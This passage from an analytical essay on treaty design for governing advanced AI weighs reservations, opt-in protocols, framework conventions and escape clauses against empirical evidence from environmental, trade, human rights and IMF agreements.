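The political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal put the argument in more general terms in 2001, in a set of conjectures about how rational governments design institutions. They expected governments to build in more flexibility when they are more uncertain about future conditions, and when they disagree more about how to divide the gains. They expected less flexibility as the number of parties grows, because renegotiation and special arrangements then cost more. (Helfer's summary has this last conjecture the wrong way round.)

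Advanced AI fits the first two conditions well, because nobody knows what a testing duty will cost in five years and the burden falls mainly on the few countries that host frontier developers. The third condition favours flexible terms in an agreement among a small group of these countries, and simpler common terms in a treaty for 190 states. But these are predictions about what governments will do, and a design can be rational for its negotiators without reducing risk.

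Governments may also be less calculating than the theory assumes. In *Treaty Options*, Galbraith (2013) used records of state behaviour and behavioural economics to argue that how a treaty frames its options matters greatly, in ways that rational-choice accounts do not predict. If she is right, choosing an opt-in or an opt-out could affect how many states accept a rule, even though governments are equally free under both.

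### Moving ahead of the slowest government

Helfer says one risk of treaty-making is a drift towards "lowest common denominator" terms, which suit the most reluctant governments. Suppose five governments negotiate a deadline for reporting AI incidents. Three would accept 72 hours, one would accept no less than 30 days, and one no less than 90 days. The shortest uniform deadline all five will accept is 90 days. If they agree on 90 days and add an optional protocol with a 72-hour deadline, three of them will report within 72 hours.

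The protocol helps only to the extent that the willing states host the activity. If the 90-day government hosts most of the laboratories, the protocol adds few early reports. It may also relieve that government of pressure to compromise, since the other four no longer need its agreement to make progress. But if that government would never have compromised, the three lose nothing by going ahead.

Some reluctance comes from domestic law rather than the government's own wishes. The US president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting consent. Law professor Edward Swaine thinks reservations may matter especially where branches of government share the power to ratify, according to a passage from his article *Reserving* quoted in the Opinio Juris blog post *Swaine on Treaty Reservations* (2006). He argues that the Rome Statute's ban on reservations contributed to the American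 decision to stay out of the International Criminal Court, though he allows that the case may be exceptional. However, a reservation that shielded American soldiers from prosecution would also have removed much of what other parties wanted from American membership.

A narrower reservation can solve a constitutional problem with little harm to other states. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it entered a reservation to Article 20, which requires states to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to hatred. The American constitution protects much of this speech. A treaty that required AI developers to publish risk assessments or block certain outputs could face similar objections in American courts.

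Countries also differ in capacity, and many have no AI safety institute to carry out audits like those Scholefield and colleagues propose. If duties were optional, such a country could accept incident reporting immediately and audits when it had the staff. Few of these countries host frontier developers, so the delay would do the other parties little harm.

### What other parties learn from a reservation

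Swaine mainly argues that reservations help the states that do not make them. A government that makes a reservation reveals at least one treaty term it cannot meet, which others may not have been able to discover, or only at great expense. He concedes that they may not learn why it objects or how strongly. According to Opinio Juris, he also defends the vague rules on reservations. He thinks these rules give other states back some control over risk by letting them withhold judgment on whether a reservation is acceptable.

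Suppose ten of a treaty's 40 parties privately intend to keep foreign inspectors out of their military data centres. If the treaty forbids reservations and all 40 sign, an outsider who doesn't know which ten will refuse must assign each party a 25 per cent chance of refusing. If the treaty allows reservations and eight of the ten make one, only two of the remaining 32 will refuse, or about 6 per cent, and the other parties can concentrate their intelligence work on the eight. But if only two of the ten make a reservation, eight of the remaining 38 will refuse, which is still 21 per cent.

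So the value of the information depends on which governments are candid. In *Qualified Ratification*, Neumayer found that liberal democracies attached more reservations and similar statements to six core human rights treaties than other countries did. A likely explanation is that governments have more reason to state their exceptions beforehand when their courts and voters may hold them to a treaty.

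Helfer describes a similar pattern in derogations, the notices by which governments suspend some human rights during an emergency. In one study covering 1976 to 2007, stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to derogate, and they generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. When states with weak courts derogated, they tended to omit these details and keep the suspension in place for years. Another study found that autocracies committed more abuses during declared emergencies, including abuses of rights that the treaties do not allow states to suspend. It found no such increase in democracies.

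This evidence weakens the information argument where AI rivals need it most. A government that plans to hide a training run has no reason to announce it in a reservation. The parties would learn from flexible terms mainly about governments that already expect outside scrutiny, although even that would help an inspectorate with limited staff. They could learn more by requiring every reservation to name the article, the facilities and the reason. A reservation that merely subjects the whole treaty to national law would then be inadmissible.

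### A framework convention for AI, step by step

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, give the most detailed account of how a flexible AI treaty might work. They note that most proposals for international AI institutions said little about treaty design, and that most proposed treaties dealt with a single issue and provided for no further agreements. They instead consider a framework convention open to all states. The Council of Europe's convention is more restrictive, since outside states can join only with the unanimous consent of its parties.

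Such a convention normally has three kinds of clause. The first sets the aims of the convention and of everything that follows it. The second states broad commitments, such as a duty to take "measures" or "steps" towards those aims, which bind the parties even while they are vague. The third creates institutions, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat, so that negotiations continue. The table applies the method to a hypothetical AI convention.

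| Stage | What governments do | What a ratifying state then owes |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Agree on aims, general duties and institutions | Nothing until enough other states ratify |
| Entry into force | Reach the required number of ratifications, say 40 | General measures to assess and reduce severe risks from advanced AI |
| First protocol | Negotiate a 72-hour incident rule in the conference of the parties | Nothing new unless it also ratifies the protocol |
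| Protocol in force | Reach the protocol's own threshold, say ten ratifications | Reports within 72 hours, if it has joined the protocol |
| Revision | Update an annex of reportable incidents, perhaps by tacit acceptance as in shipping | Reports under the new list, if it has joined the protocol and not objected in time |

A state usually has to join the convention before it can join a protocol. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer's argument that a seat at the conference is valuable in itself. A government that joins gives up some of its freedom to pick different negotiating partners for each new issue, which assures the other members that they can take part in later talks. For small states, which may otherwise be left out of an agreement between the United States and China, that assurance could be reason enough to join.

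The method can combine optional parts with mandatory ones. The Montreal Protocol, which bans all reservations, is a protocol to a framework convention on the ozone layer. Governments could join the convention without joining the protocol, but those that ratified the protocol had to accept all of it.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 discussion paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, applied this model to advanced AI. They wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. Their convention would establish an objective, principles and organising bodies, and separate protocols would deal with particular problems. They wanted it to help countries share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks and make legitimate decisions about how to govern the technology. The risks the paper discusses include the use of AI as a weapon and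 the loss of human control over it.

This breadth makes bargaining easier. A country with no frontier developers may care little about training limits but a great deal about access to AI for its hospitals and schools. Under one convention, it could support a safety protocol in exchange for help under a benefits protocol. But governments could also ratify the benefits protocol and ignore the safety protocol. Negotiators could prevent this by offering money or technology only to states that have joined the safety protocol.

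Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, brought the idea to the United Nations General Assembly on 26 September 2026. He asked states to "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He called for rigorous tests before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested that AI might need an international institution to set common technical standards, comparable to the agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a similar call for a common legal framework at the same Assembly.

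Balakrishnan thought it was too late for a halt, given great-power rivalry and the money at stake. A framework convention suits that judgment, since governments could start one without first agreeing on a limit. But he also compared the rules he wanted to traffic lights, which mean the same thing to drivers in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore. That comparison fits opt-in duties less well, because drivers may not choose which colours to obey. Garekar reports no proposal from him on which duties would be common and which optional, and that division would determine how much the convention achieved.

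### Standards that may soon be out of date

Supporters of flexible rules also argue that because model evaluation is still immature, a single rule adopted by every state now could commit them all to the same mistake.

A threshold can also become outdated before it takes effect. Suppose negotiators settle on 10²⁵ FLOP and the treaty enters into force five years later. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could by then reach the capability that the negotiators had in mind with about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/243 of the threshold. The rule might still burden large but harmless models, such as those for weather forecasting.

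With optional or variable rules, governments could try different standards and compare them. One country might test AI models for dangerous skills before release, while another relied on monitoring afterwards. If each published which hazards its method had caught and missed, a later protocol could adopt the better one. Villalobos and Maas describe a hybrid convention based on the same reasoning. Its main text would set specific duties where states already agree, and later protocols would address uncertain or disputed questions.

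Supporters of uniform rules can fairly reply that a uniform rule need not be permanent, since the parties to the Montreal Protocol repeatedly tightened its timetable for everyone. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal distinguished between clauses that excuse one state from a rule and clauses that let the parties change the rule itself. Immature science is a strong reason to let the parties change a rule. It is a reason to excuse individual states only if governments learn something useful from their differences, or if they cannot agree on any common standard.

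The argument is also weaker for irreversible harms. Countries that try different methods of incident reporting will probably learn from one another's failures, but if they try different limits on training systems that might escape human control, one country's failure could harm them all.

### Free choices, missing protocols and later exemptions

Critics expect governments to choose only duties that place no burden on them. A state without frontier laboratories might ratify a strict testing protocol for the prestige, while the states that host the laboratories ratify only the vague convention. The reciprocity that Parisi and Ševčenko describe does little to deter this when only one side has much to report. Negotiators can do more by limiting which duties are optional. Swaine points to the Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which allows reservations to some provisions but not others. An AI treaty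 could require states that host large data centres to accept the testing protocol when they join, and leave it optional for other states.

Another worry is that the protocols may never follow. Governments adopted the ozone convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol only two years later, before the convention had entered into force. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules on transport in 1989 and left liability for damage to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect. Specific duties came quickly when producers expected to manage without the banned chemicals, but stalled when someone would have had to pay for damage. Tests that might delay a profitable AI model look more like the liability protocol.

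Villalobos and Maas accept that a framework convention for AI could turn out as ineffective as many earlier ones, so they want the convention itself to contain strong duties and means of enforcement, at least on issues where states already converge. The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel, which suggests that notice of serious incidents may be one such issue. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian statement support mandatory testing, but neither the United States nor China is among them.

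Helfer warns that flexible terms may also discourage the states that do want to cooperate. Suppose a national testing centre costs 10 and is worth 15, but only if a partner keeps to the same testing duty. The centre is worth building only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to comply. A clause that lets the partner suspend the duty at will could push the likelihood below that level.

This objection applies more to some tools than to others. A state makes any reservations by the time it joins, so its partners know about them before they spend any money. With opt-ins, partners can likewise see who has accepted a protocol. Escape and withdrawal clauses create more doubt, since a party can use them years later. Long notice periods and penalties for suspension reduce that doubt, but they also make the clauses less useful as insurance.

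Governments have rarely withdrawn from treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations. Only 191 of the agreements, about 3.5 per cent, had any withdrawals, and in some cases governments were just replacing an old treaty with a newer version. But the count leaves out threats to withdraw, which can be enough to win changes. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States used both threats and actual withdrawals to press for changes in the International Labour Organization and UNESCO. A government that hosts leading AI laboratories could use the same method to weaken a testing rule. Supporters of flexible treaties can reply that uniform treaties usually allow withdrawal too, and that a government able to drop one clause has less need to threaten to leave the whole agreement.

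## Do flexible treaties attract more states?

The case for flexible terms depends on their bringing in governments that would otherwise stay out. Finke assumes they would do this for AI agreements. He expects governments to prefer agreements with a plausible exit, because their views on AI's risks and benefits may change faster than those in other fields. He also thinks members are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty. Evidence from older treaties can test only parts of this reasoning, because researchers have studied numerical targets, escape clauses and reservations but can rarely observe what a government would have done under different terms.

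### Demanding terms in environmental treaties

Many political scientists believe treaties face a trade-off between depth and participation, because each extra demand drives some states away. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this idea on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted each text's ratifications up to 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180, and recorded whether it contained features such as a numerical target. They used a regression to estimate how the count varied with each feature, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open to ratification. The ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors they report.

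| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |

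The result for targets supports the trade-off, but the results for monitoring and enforcement do not. These two estimates are too imprecise to rule out a loss of a fifth of ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues also concede that monitoring and enforcement in environmental treaties may be too weak to worry any government. If so, their findings on these provisions would not apply to an AI treaty that sends inspectors into data centres.

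Even the result for targets is fragile. In an earlier working paper with almost the same title, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues found that specific obligations had a small, negative and statistically insignificant effect. In the published version the effect is significant, but its range comes close to zero. That result held in several checks, including one that excluded all protocols and left 143 treaties.

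Two members of the team, Spilker and Koubi, later reached a more pessimistic conclusion from related data in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles* (2016). They followed about 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000, recording each year whether a country had ratified each treaty. They classified treaties as "hard" or "soft" based on numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and dispute settlement. Governments were less likely to ratify the hard ones. But grouping these features together can hide differences among them, since dispute settlement on its own was associated with more ratifications in the 2013 analysis. Spilker and Koubi also found that countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority were less likely to ratify. The United States has such a rule for treaties that need the Senate's consent.

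The effect of aid to developing countries looks too large to be purely causal. Treaties with this aid had about 7.5 times as many ratifications as similar treaties without it. The regression predicts 145 ratifications for the Montreal Protocol, and removing the aid would cut the prediction to about 19, which is hard to believe. More likely, negotiators offer aid when they already want nearly every country to join. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but could not correct for it. They add that negotiators may weaken targets in advance to avoid losing reluctant states. If so, the table understates how much demanding targets deter states from joining.

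Some of the aid effect is probably real, and it was stronger among the poorest countries. An AI treaty could therefore gain many members by paying for training, equipment and testing staff. But those members would host few frontier laboratories, and the same offer would do little to persuade the United States or China to join.

None of these results measures the effect of reservations or opt-outs. Bernauer and colleagues left out flexibility clauses because they were comparing two schools of thought, one stressing punishment and the other help and negotiation, and both predict that flexible terms raise participation. They cite a 2008 study by Jana von Stein, who argued that such terms can deter defection without deterring participation and found partial support for this. Bernauer and colleagues' own result concerns how precise a treaty's terms are. A vague duty to take "appropriate measures"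 gives every government some freedom without formal notice, but governments that dislike a number in a treaty might not join even if they could enter a reservation to it.

### An escape clause in trade law

Antidumping rules in world trade provide evidence on a formal flexibility clause. They let a government put an extra duty on imports that foreign companies sell below their normal price, if those imports injure its own producers. The government can thus suspend part of a trade promise without leaving the World Trade Organization (WTO), and unlike the safeguard in Article XIX, the duty requires no compensation. All WTO members have the right to use the clause, but some can't because they lack the necessary domestic law or an agency to investigate complaints.

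Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that states with an antidumping mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO than states without one. They also agreed to tighter tariff ceilings and charged lower tariffs in practice. The tariff results matter most for the trade-off between participation and depth, because they suggest that an escape clause can increase both. A government that can protect its steel industry in an emergency may be willing to promise lower tariffs on everything else.

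Cause and effect could also run the other way. A government that has already decided to open its markets might pass an antidumping law to reassure its manufacturers, and Kucik and Reinhardt found that states joining the WTO were more likely to adopt one. They therefore modelled the decision to adopt the law together with its apparent effects, and the results held. This method depends on assumptions about why only some governments adopt the law, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment would be.

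An escape clause cannot make a government want an AI treaty that it expects to gain nothing from. New WTO members gain access to foreign markets, which makes membership attractive even without the escape clause. A treaty that only required tests of AI models would offer much less. The closest AI equivalent to the WTO would give members access to chips or foreign markets and require AI models to be tested, but let members suspend that requirement on stated grounds.

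### What the use of reservations reveals

Reservations are common in human rights law. McKibben and Western (2018), in *‘Reserved Ratification’*, built a dataset of states' reservations to human rights treaties registered with the United Nations. They argue that reservations reduce the domestic risks of ratifying. A head of government who wants to ratify a treaty that conflicts with national policy can use a reservation to guard against challenges from judges, legislators or other opponents. They found that the type of reservation varied with the government's own practices and its relations with the legislature and the courts.

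Frequent use of reservations does not show that governments would have stayed out without them. Suppose that 30 of a treaty's 100 ratifications carry a reservation. If reservations had been banned, the treaty could have had anywhere from 70 ratifications, if all 30 governments had refused to join, to 100, if all of them had ratified anyway. Some governments might also have joined later, after changing a law.

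Neumayer tested two rival explanations of why states use reservations. The first is that reservations let states that take human rights seriously allow for national differences, so liberal democracies should enter more of them. The second is that governments use reservations to avoid their obligations, so liberal democracies should enter fewer. He found that liberal democracies attached more reservations and similar statements, which fits the first explanation. This also suggests that a ban on reservations would reduce uptake among governments that fear their own courts, since they could not adjust the text. A government with weak courts has less reason to stay out, because it can ratify in full and ignore the parts it dislikes.

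Reservations also depend on what a provision requires. In *Reserving Rights*, Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) coded reservations to the ten core human rights treaties paragraph by paragraph. They found that states were more likely to enter reservations to demanding provisions, meaning those that created strong, precise obligations requiring action at home. Governments seem to weigh each obligation separately, whatever their political or legal system. A state enters a reservation to a given provision only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so a typical reserving state keeps nearly all of the text.

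Allowing reservations is not always enough to bring a state into a treaty. The Convention on the Rights of the Child permits any reservation compatible with its object and purpose, and it now has 196 parties. The United States signed it in February 1995. *Reservations to the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1996) predicted that any American ratification would come with a substantial list of reservations, but the United States has still not ratified. The freedom to make reservations does not overcome opposition to a treaty as a whole, and the US government has described its position on global AI rules as opposition of this kind.

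### From Kyoto to Paris

The two main climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, show how much the measure of participation matters. Both forbid reservations, but they differ in who sets each country's target for greenhouse gas emissions. Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol agreed on a target for each listed industrial state and set none for developing countries, while every party to the Paris Agreement sets its own target.

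| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Time from adoption to entry into force | Over seven years | Under eleven months |
| Parties, including the EU | 192 | 195 at its peak, 194 after the American exit in 2026 |
| Who must have a target | Listed industrial states | Every party |
| Who sets it | Negotiators | The state itself |
| Duty to reach it | Yes | No, only to pursue measures towards it |
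| Penalty for missing it | Make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period | None |
| United States | Signed in 1998, never ratified | Joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left in 2026 |

By the number of parties, the more flexible design gained almost nothing. Kyoto was already close to universal because most of its members had no target to meet. Bernauer and colleagues' data fit this explanation. They counted 170 ratifications for the framework convention on climate change, which had no binding targets, and 109 for Kyoto. But the convention had been open for about six years longer, and Kyoto gathered ratifications slightly faster per year, at 13.6 against 12.1. (Their count for Kyoto is too low, since 141 parties had ratified by the time it took effect in February 2005, so the gap in speed was probably larger.)

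Kyoto and Paris have similar numbers of members, but far more states have targets under Paris. Kyoto's first round of targets, for 2008 to 2012, bound fewer than 40 states. Canada left before that round's final accounting, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second round, which covered only about 15 per cent of world emissions. Under Paris, nearly every country, including China and India, has a stated target and must report on its progress. A flexible AI treaty could likewise place duties on far more of the states that host advanced laboratories than a uniform one would, even if both had the same number of members.

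The Paris design also let the United States join, but it left American membership dependent on who was president. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would limit rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, and President Clinton never submitted Kyoto for the Senate's consent. In the last hours of the Paris talks, American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence on rich countries' targets. This kept the targets from being legally binding, so President Obama could accept the agreement without a Senate vote. President Trump could then leave without one, President Biden could rejoin, and Trump could leave again.

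Paris lost depth relative to Kyoto by dropping the duty to meet a fixed emissions target and the penalty for missing it. The loss was smaller than the texts suggest, because Kyoto's penalty had little force against a state that left or declined to join the next round. For developing countries, Paris was deeper because it required them to set targets, which Kyoto had not.

Whether that exchange reduces total emissions depends on how states react to each other. Suppose a treaty requires every member to cut emissions by 50 per cent, and states that produce 40 per cent of the world's emissions join. World emissions fall by 20 per cent. If negotiators lower the requirement to 10 per cent and every state joins, world emissions fall by only 10 per cent. If each state instead chooses its own target, the willing states might still cut by 50 per cent and the rest by 5 per cent, for a total of 23 per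 cent. Bernauer and colleagues cite a 2004 formal model by Michael Gilligan in which the trade-off between depth and participation arises only when all members must adopt the same level of policy.

However, the willing states may cut by less than 50 per cent once they see how little others have promised. If they cut by only 30 per cent, the total cut is 15 per cent, which is less than the small group would have achieved under the fixed rule. This reaction is a serious danger for limits on AI training, where a government that holds back fears that its rival will overtake it. It matters less for incident reporting, because a warning from one state is useful even when another reports late.

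The comparison cannot show that self-chosen targets led states to join the Paris Agreement quickly. Between the two agreements, China became the world's largest emitter and clean energy became much cheaper. The United States and China had also announced national targets together in November 2014, a year before the Paris conference. Their agreement probably made it easier for others to join, and a private understanding between the same two governments could attract as many states to an AI treaty as flexible terms would.

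### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

Comparing the membership of treaties that allow reservations with that of treaties that ban them could be badly misleading, because negotiators choose the clause to suit the treaty. Suppose demanding treaties allow reservations and attract 80 states each, but would have attracted only 60 each under a ban. Easy treaties ban reservations and attract 100 states each. Reservations would then appear to lower membership by 20 states per treaty, even though they raised it by 20 for the demanding treaties.

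A better test would compare treaties with similar duties, potential members and dates but different reservation clauses. Two human rights protocols fit this description fairly closely. Both let individuals bring complaints to a UN committee, one under the covenant on civil and political rights and the other under the convention on discrimination against women. The first doesn't mention reservations, so states may enter any that are compatible with its purpose, and many have, while the second forbids them. Each has somewhat more than 110 parties, and the second, which opened 33 years after the first, took less time to reach that number. This is evidence against a large effect from banning reservations. But the second may also have gained parties because it lets states opt out of a separate inquiry procedure, and because more governments were used to such complaints by the time it opened. One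 imperfect pair is too little evidence to settle the question, but twenty or thirty pairs would be informative.

Researchers could also look for treaties that changed their rules after some states had joined, and check whether governments that had cited the old rules as their reason for staying out then joined faster than others. One such case is the 1994 revision of the seabed rules, after which Germany and Britain soon joined. But that revision changed the duties for every state, so it is evidence about the effect of weaker terms rather than individual exemptions.

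No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to compare similar treaties with different reservation clauses. The nearest recent work concerns other parts of treaty design. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) deals with minimum participation rules, which prevent a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. Such rules can reassure a government that it will not be bound alone, but they can also give one state leverage, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol. It required ratification by industrial states responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, refused to ratify, so the protocol could not take effect until Russia, with 17 per cent, ratified in 2004. Any comparison of reservation clauses would have to account for these thresholds.

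Exit clauses have also received little attention. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) examines whether a withdrawal clause with a particular notice period attracts more signatories, and reports that little was known about the link in practice. Finke's expectation that governments prefer a plausible exit therefore has more theoretical than empirical support.

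Experiments avoid the problem of negotiators choosing the clause, because the researcher assigns the terms at random. *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* reports a large survey experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, in which public support for a climate agreement depended significantly on its costs, membership and enforcement. But voters do not ratify treaties, and survey respondents face no consequences for their answers.

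Policymakers are better subjects, though they are harder to recruit. *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation* describes an experiment with 95 high-level policy elites that tested whether leaders avoid an agreement when they expect their own country to break it. Researchers could adapt this method to AI by showing officials copies of a draft treaty that differ in one clause, such as a ban on reservations that appears in only half of them. Officials from countries with frontier laboratories would be the most useful participants, and their answers would at least show whether the clause affects their willingness to join.

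## Do states keep the obligations they choose?

A government that joins a treaty because its terms are flexible still has to carry out the duties it accepted. A good compliance record is weak evidence that the treaty changed the government's conduct, because the government may have used reservations to opt out of the hard duties and may have been meeting the rest before it joined.

### Good compliance with easy treaties

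By the early 1990s many scholars had concluded that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called them the "managerial" school. Managerial scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or economic shocks outside a government's control. They recommended better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more openness about each party's conduct.

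Downs and colleagues accepted that states had a good record of compliance, but did not accept the conclusion drawn from it. Governments choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. Downs and colleagues pointed out that a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

Their theory predicts that deeper treaties need stronger punishments. Suppose a government gains *G* once by cheating, and the other parties respond by suspending the treaty for *T* years, so the government loses a benefit *L* each year. If a loss counts for 5 per cent less with each year of delay, cheating brings no net gain as long as *G* is no more than *L* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ). The table applies this condition to three invented treaties.

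| Treaty | Gain from cheating | Benefit lost each year | Shortest suspension that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 3 | 2 | Two years |
| Deeper | 30 | 4 | Ten years |
| Deepest | 100 | 5 | None, since even permanent suspension takes away only 95 |

In Downs and colleagues' example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. In an AI treaty, the threat of losing other countries' incident reports might be enough to make a government file its own on time, but it would hardly deter a government that expected a lasting military advantage from a secret training run.

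To test the theory, they looked for deep treaties without enforcement and found few. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. They also cited research from 1994 that found the Montreal Protocol mostly codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. This finding weakens the Protocol as a model for AI, though the research was done too early to assess the complete phase-out that followed.

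Trade law fits the theory better. As governments took on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. A government that lost a trade dispute could previously block the ruling, but under the World Trade Organization it can do so only if every other member agrees.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which Finke counts as a relative success, had ambitious limits but no effective enforcement. Downs and colleagues report that it had more compliance problems than any other arms control agreement. Two American aircraft carriers were almost 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. American officials missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those they knew of.

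Enforcement can improve compliance, as rules on oil tankers show. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. A ship without the right certificate could be detained, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. An AI treaty might do better with rules about equipment in data centres than with rules about conduct that inspectors rarely see.

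The theory is hard to refute, however. Two treaties from the end of the Cold War deeply cut missiles and warheads without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues partly discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing, which made its earlier behavior an unfair baseline. That is reasonable, but one could find a similar change behind most deep agreements. Downs and colleagues also concede that nobody can directly observe how much a government would gain from cheating.

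### An opt-in at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) runs one of the most closely studied opt-ins. A member that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports or interest on foreign debt. A member that has not accepted it can keep its existing restrictions indefinitely. Acceptance is permanent. The Fund does not directly reward acceptance and has very rarely punished a member that broke the rule.

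Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments accept Article VIII to reassure investors, and that markets enforce the commitment because breaking a public legal promise damages a government's reputation. She used yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997 and controlled for measurable influences such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. Governments that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than similar governments that had not. The effect was strongest in the first few years after a government had lifted its restrictions.

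In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) reanalysed the same data. Governments that had accepted the duty restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 per cent (1,326 of 1,746) for those that had not. Simmons's largest estimate is only about half of this raw 50-percentage-point gap, and von Stein argued that even that estimate was too high.

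She first noted that, among governments that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before acceptance. In those years they behaved much like governments that had already accepted, as one would expect if the duty attracted governments that had already changed their policy. The Fund also encouraged this order, usually urging members to accept only after they had lifted most of their restrictions.

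Some causes of acceptance are hard to measure, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. If such a belief makes a government both more likely to accept and less likely to restrict, a researcher using ordinary methods will mistake the belief's effect for the treaty's. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together. One predicted acceptance, one predicted restrictions among governments that had accepted, and one predicted restrictions among those that had not.

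Von Stein used the equations to estimate the correlation between the unmeasured causes of acceptance and those of restrictions. For governments that had accepted, it was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that made them more likely to accept also tended to make them less likely to have restrictions. For the others it was −0.34, which could have been due to chance. After correcting for these correlations, she found that acceptance lowered the likelihood of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a government opened its payments, and by almost nothing later. She concluded that selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect a standard model would find, depending on the year.

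Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. A government may accept a duty because it expects to comply, then keep complying under unexpected pressure to stop because it has given its word. They added that changes governments make before accepting a treaty may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments make them in order to qualify.

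Simmons and Hopkins also found statistical problems in von Stein's model. It included a variable that marked the years after acceptance, which almost perfectly predicted whether a government had accepted. Under those conditions the method does not yield reliable estimates. When they reran her model without the correction for selection, the estimated effect rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points a year after the last restriction. Most of the drop from Simmons's original figure came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time.

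They then tried matching. They tried to pair each country that accepted Article VIII in the fifth year with one that did not, but that had a similar economy and the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They also matched on signs of a government's will to liberalise, such as openness to foreign capital. They found partners for 42 to 47 of 66 accepting countries, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

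| Estimate | Reduction in the likelihood of restrictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Raw gap | 50 |
| Simmons | Up to 27 |
| Von Stein, first year after opening | 13 |
| Von Stein, later years | Almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, year of acceptance | 17.7 (95 per cent range −0.7 to 35.6) |
| Simmons and Hopkins, following year | 24.2 (95 per cent range 3.9 to 43.1) |

The matching result is good evidence that acceptance had some effect, but the range is very wide, and matching cannot account for causes that nobody measured. In the matched sample that Simmons and Hopkins describe in detail, about two-thirds of the accepting countries still had restrictions the year before they accepted. The result may not apply to countries that had lifted theirs long before accepting, since they may have had less left to change.

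Neither side's figures show that the treaty caused the whole gap between governments that accepted it and those that did not. At least half of the gap seems to reflect which governments accepted, or other differences between the two groups. If the rate of untested releases were 50 percentage points lower among members of an optional AI testing protocol than among non-members, the protocol itself might account for 25 of those points or for very few.

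The effect of acceptance may also fade when a government changes. In a later study that also used matching, Warren and co-authors found that shifts in the governing party's ideology, to the left or the right, changed how likely a country was to comply. A frontier AI protocol would probably have to survive several such shifts in its most important members.

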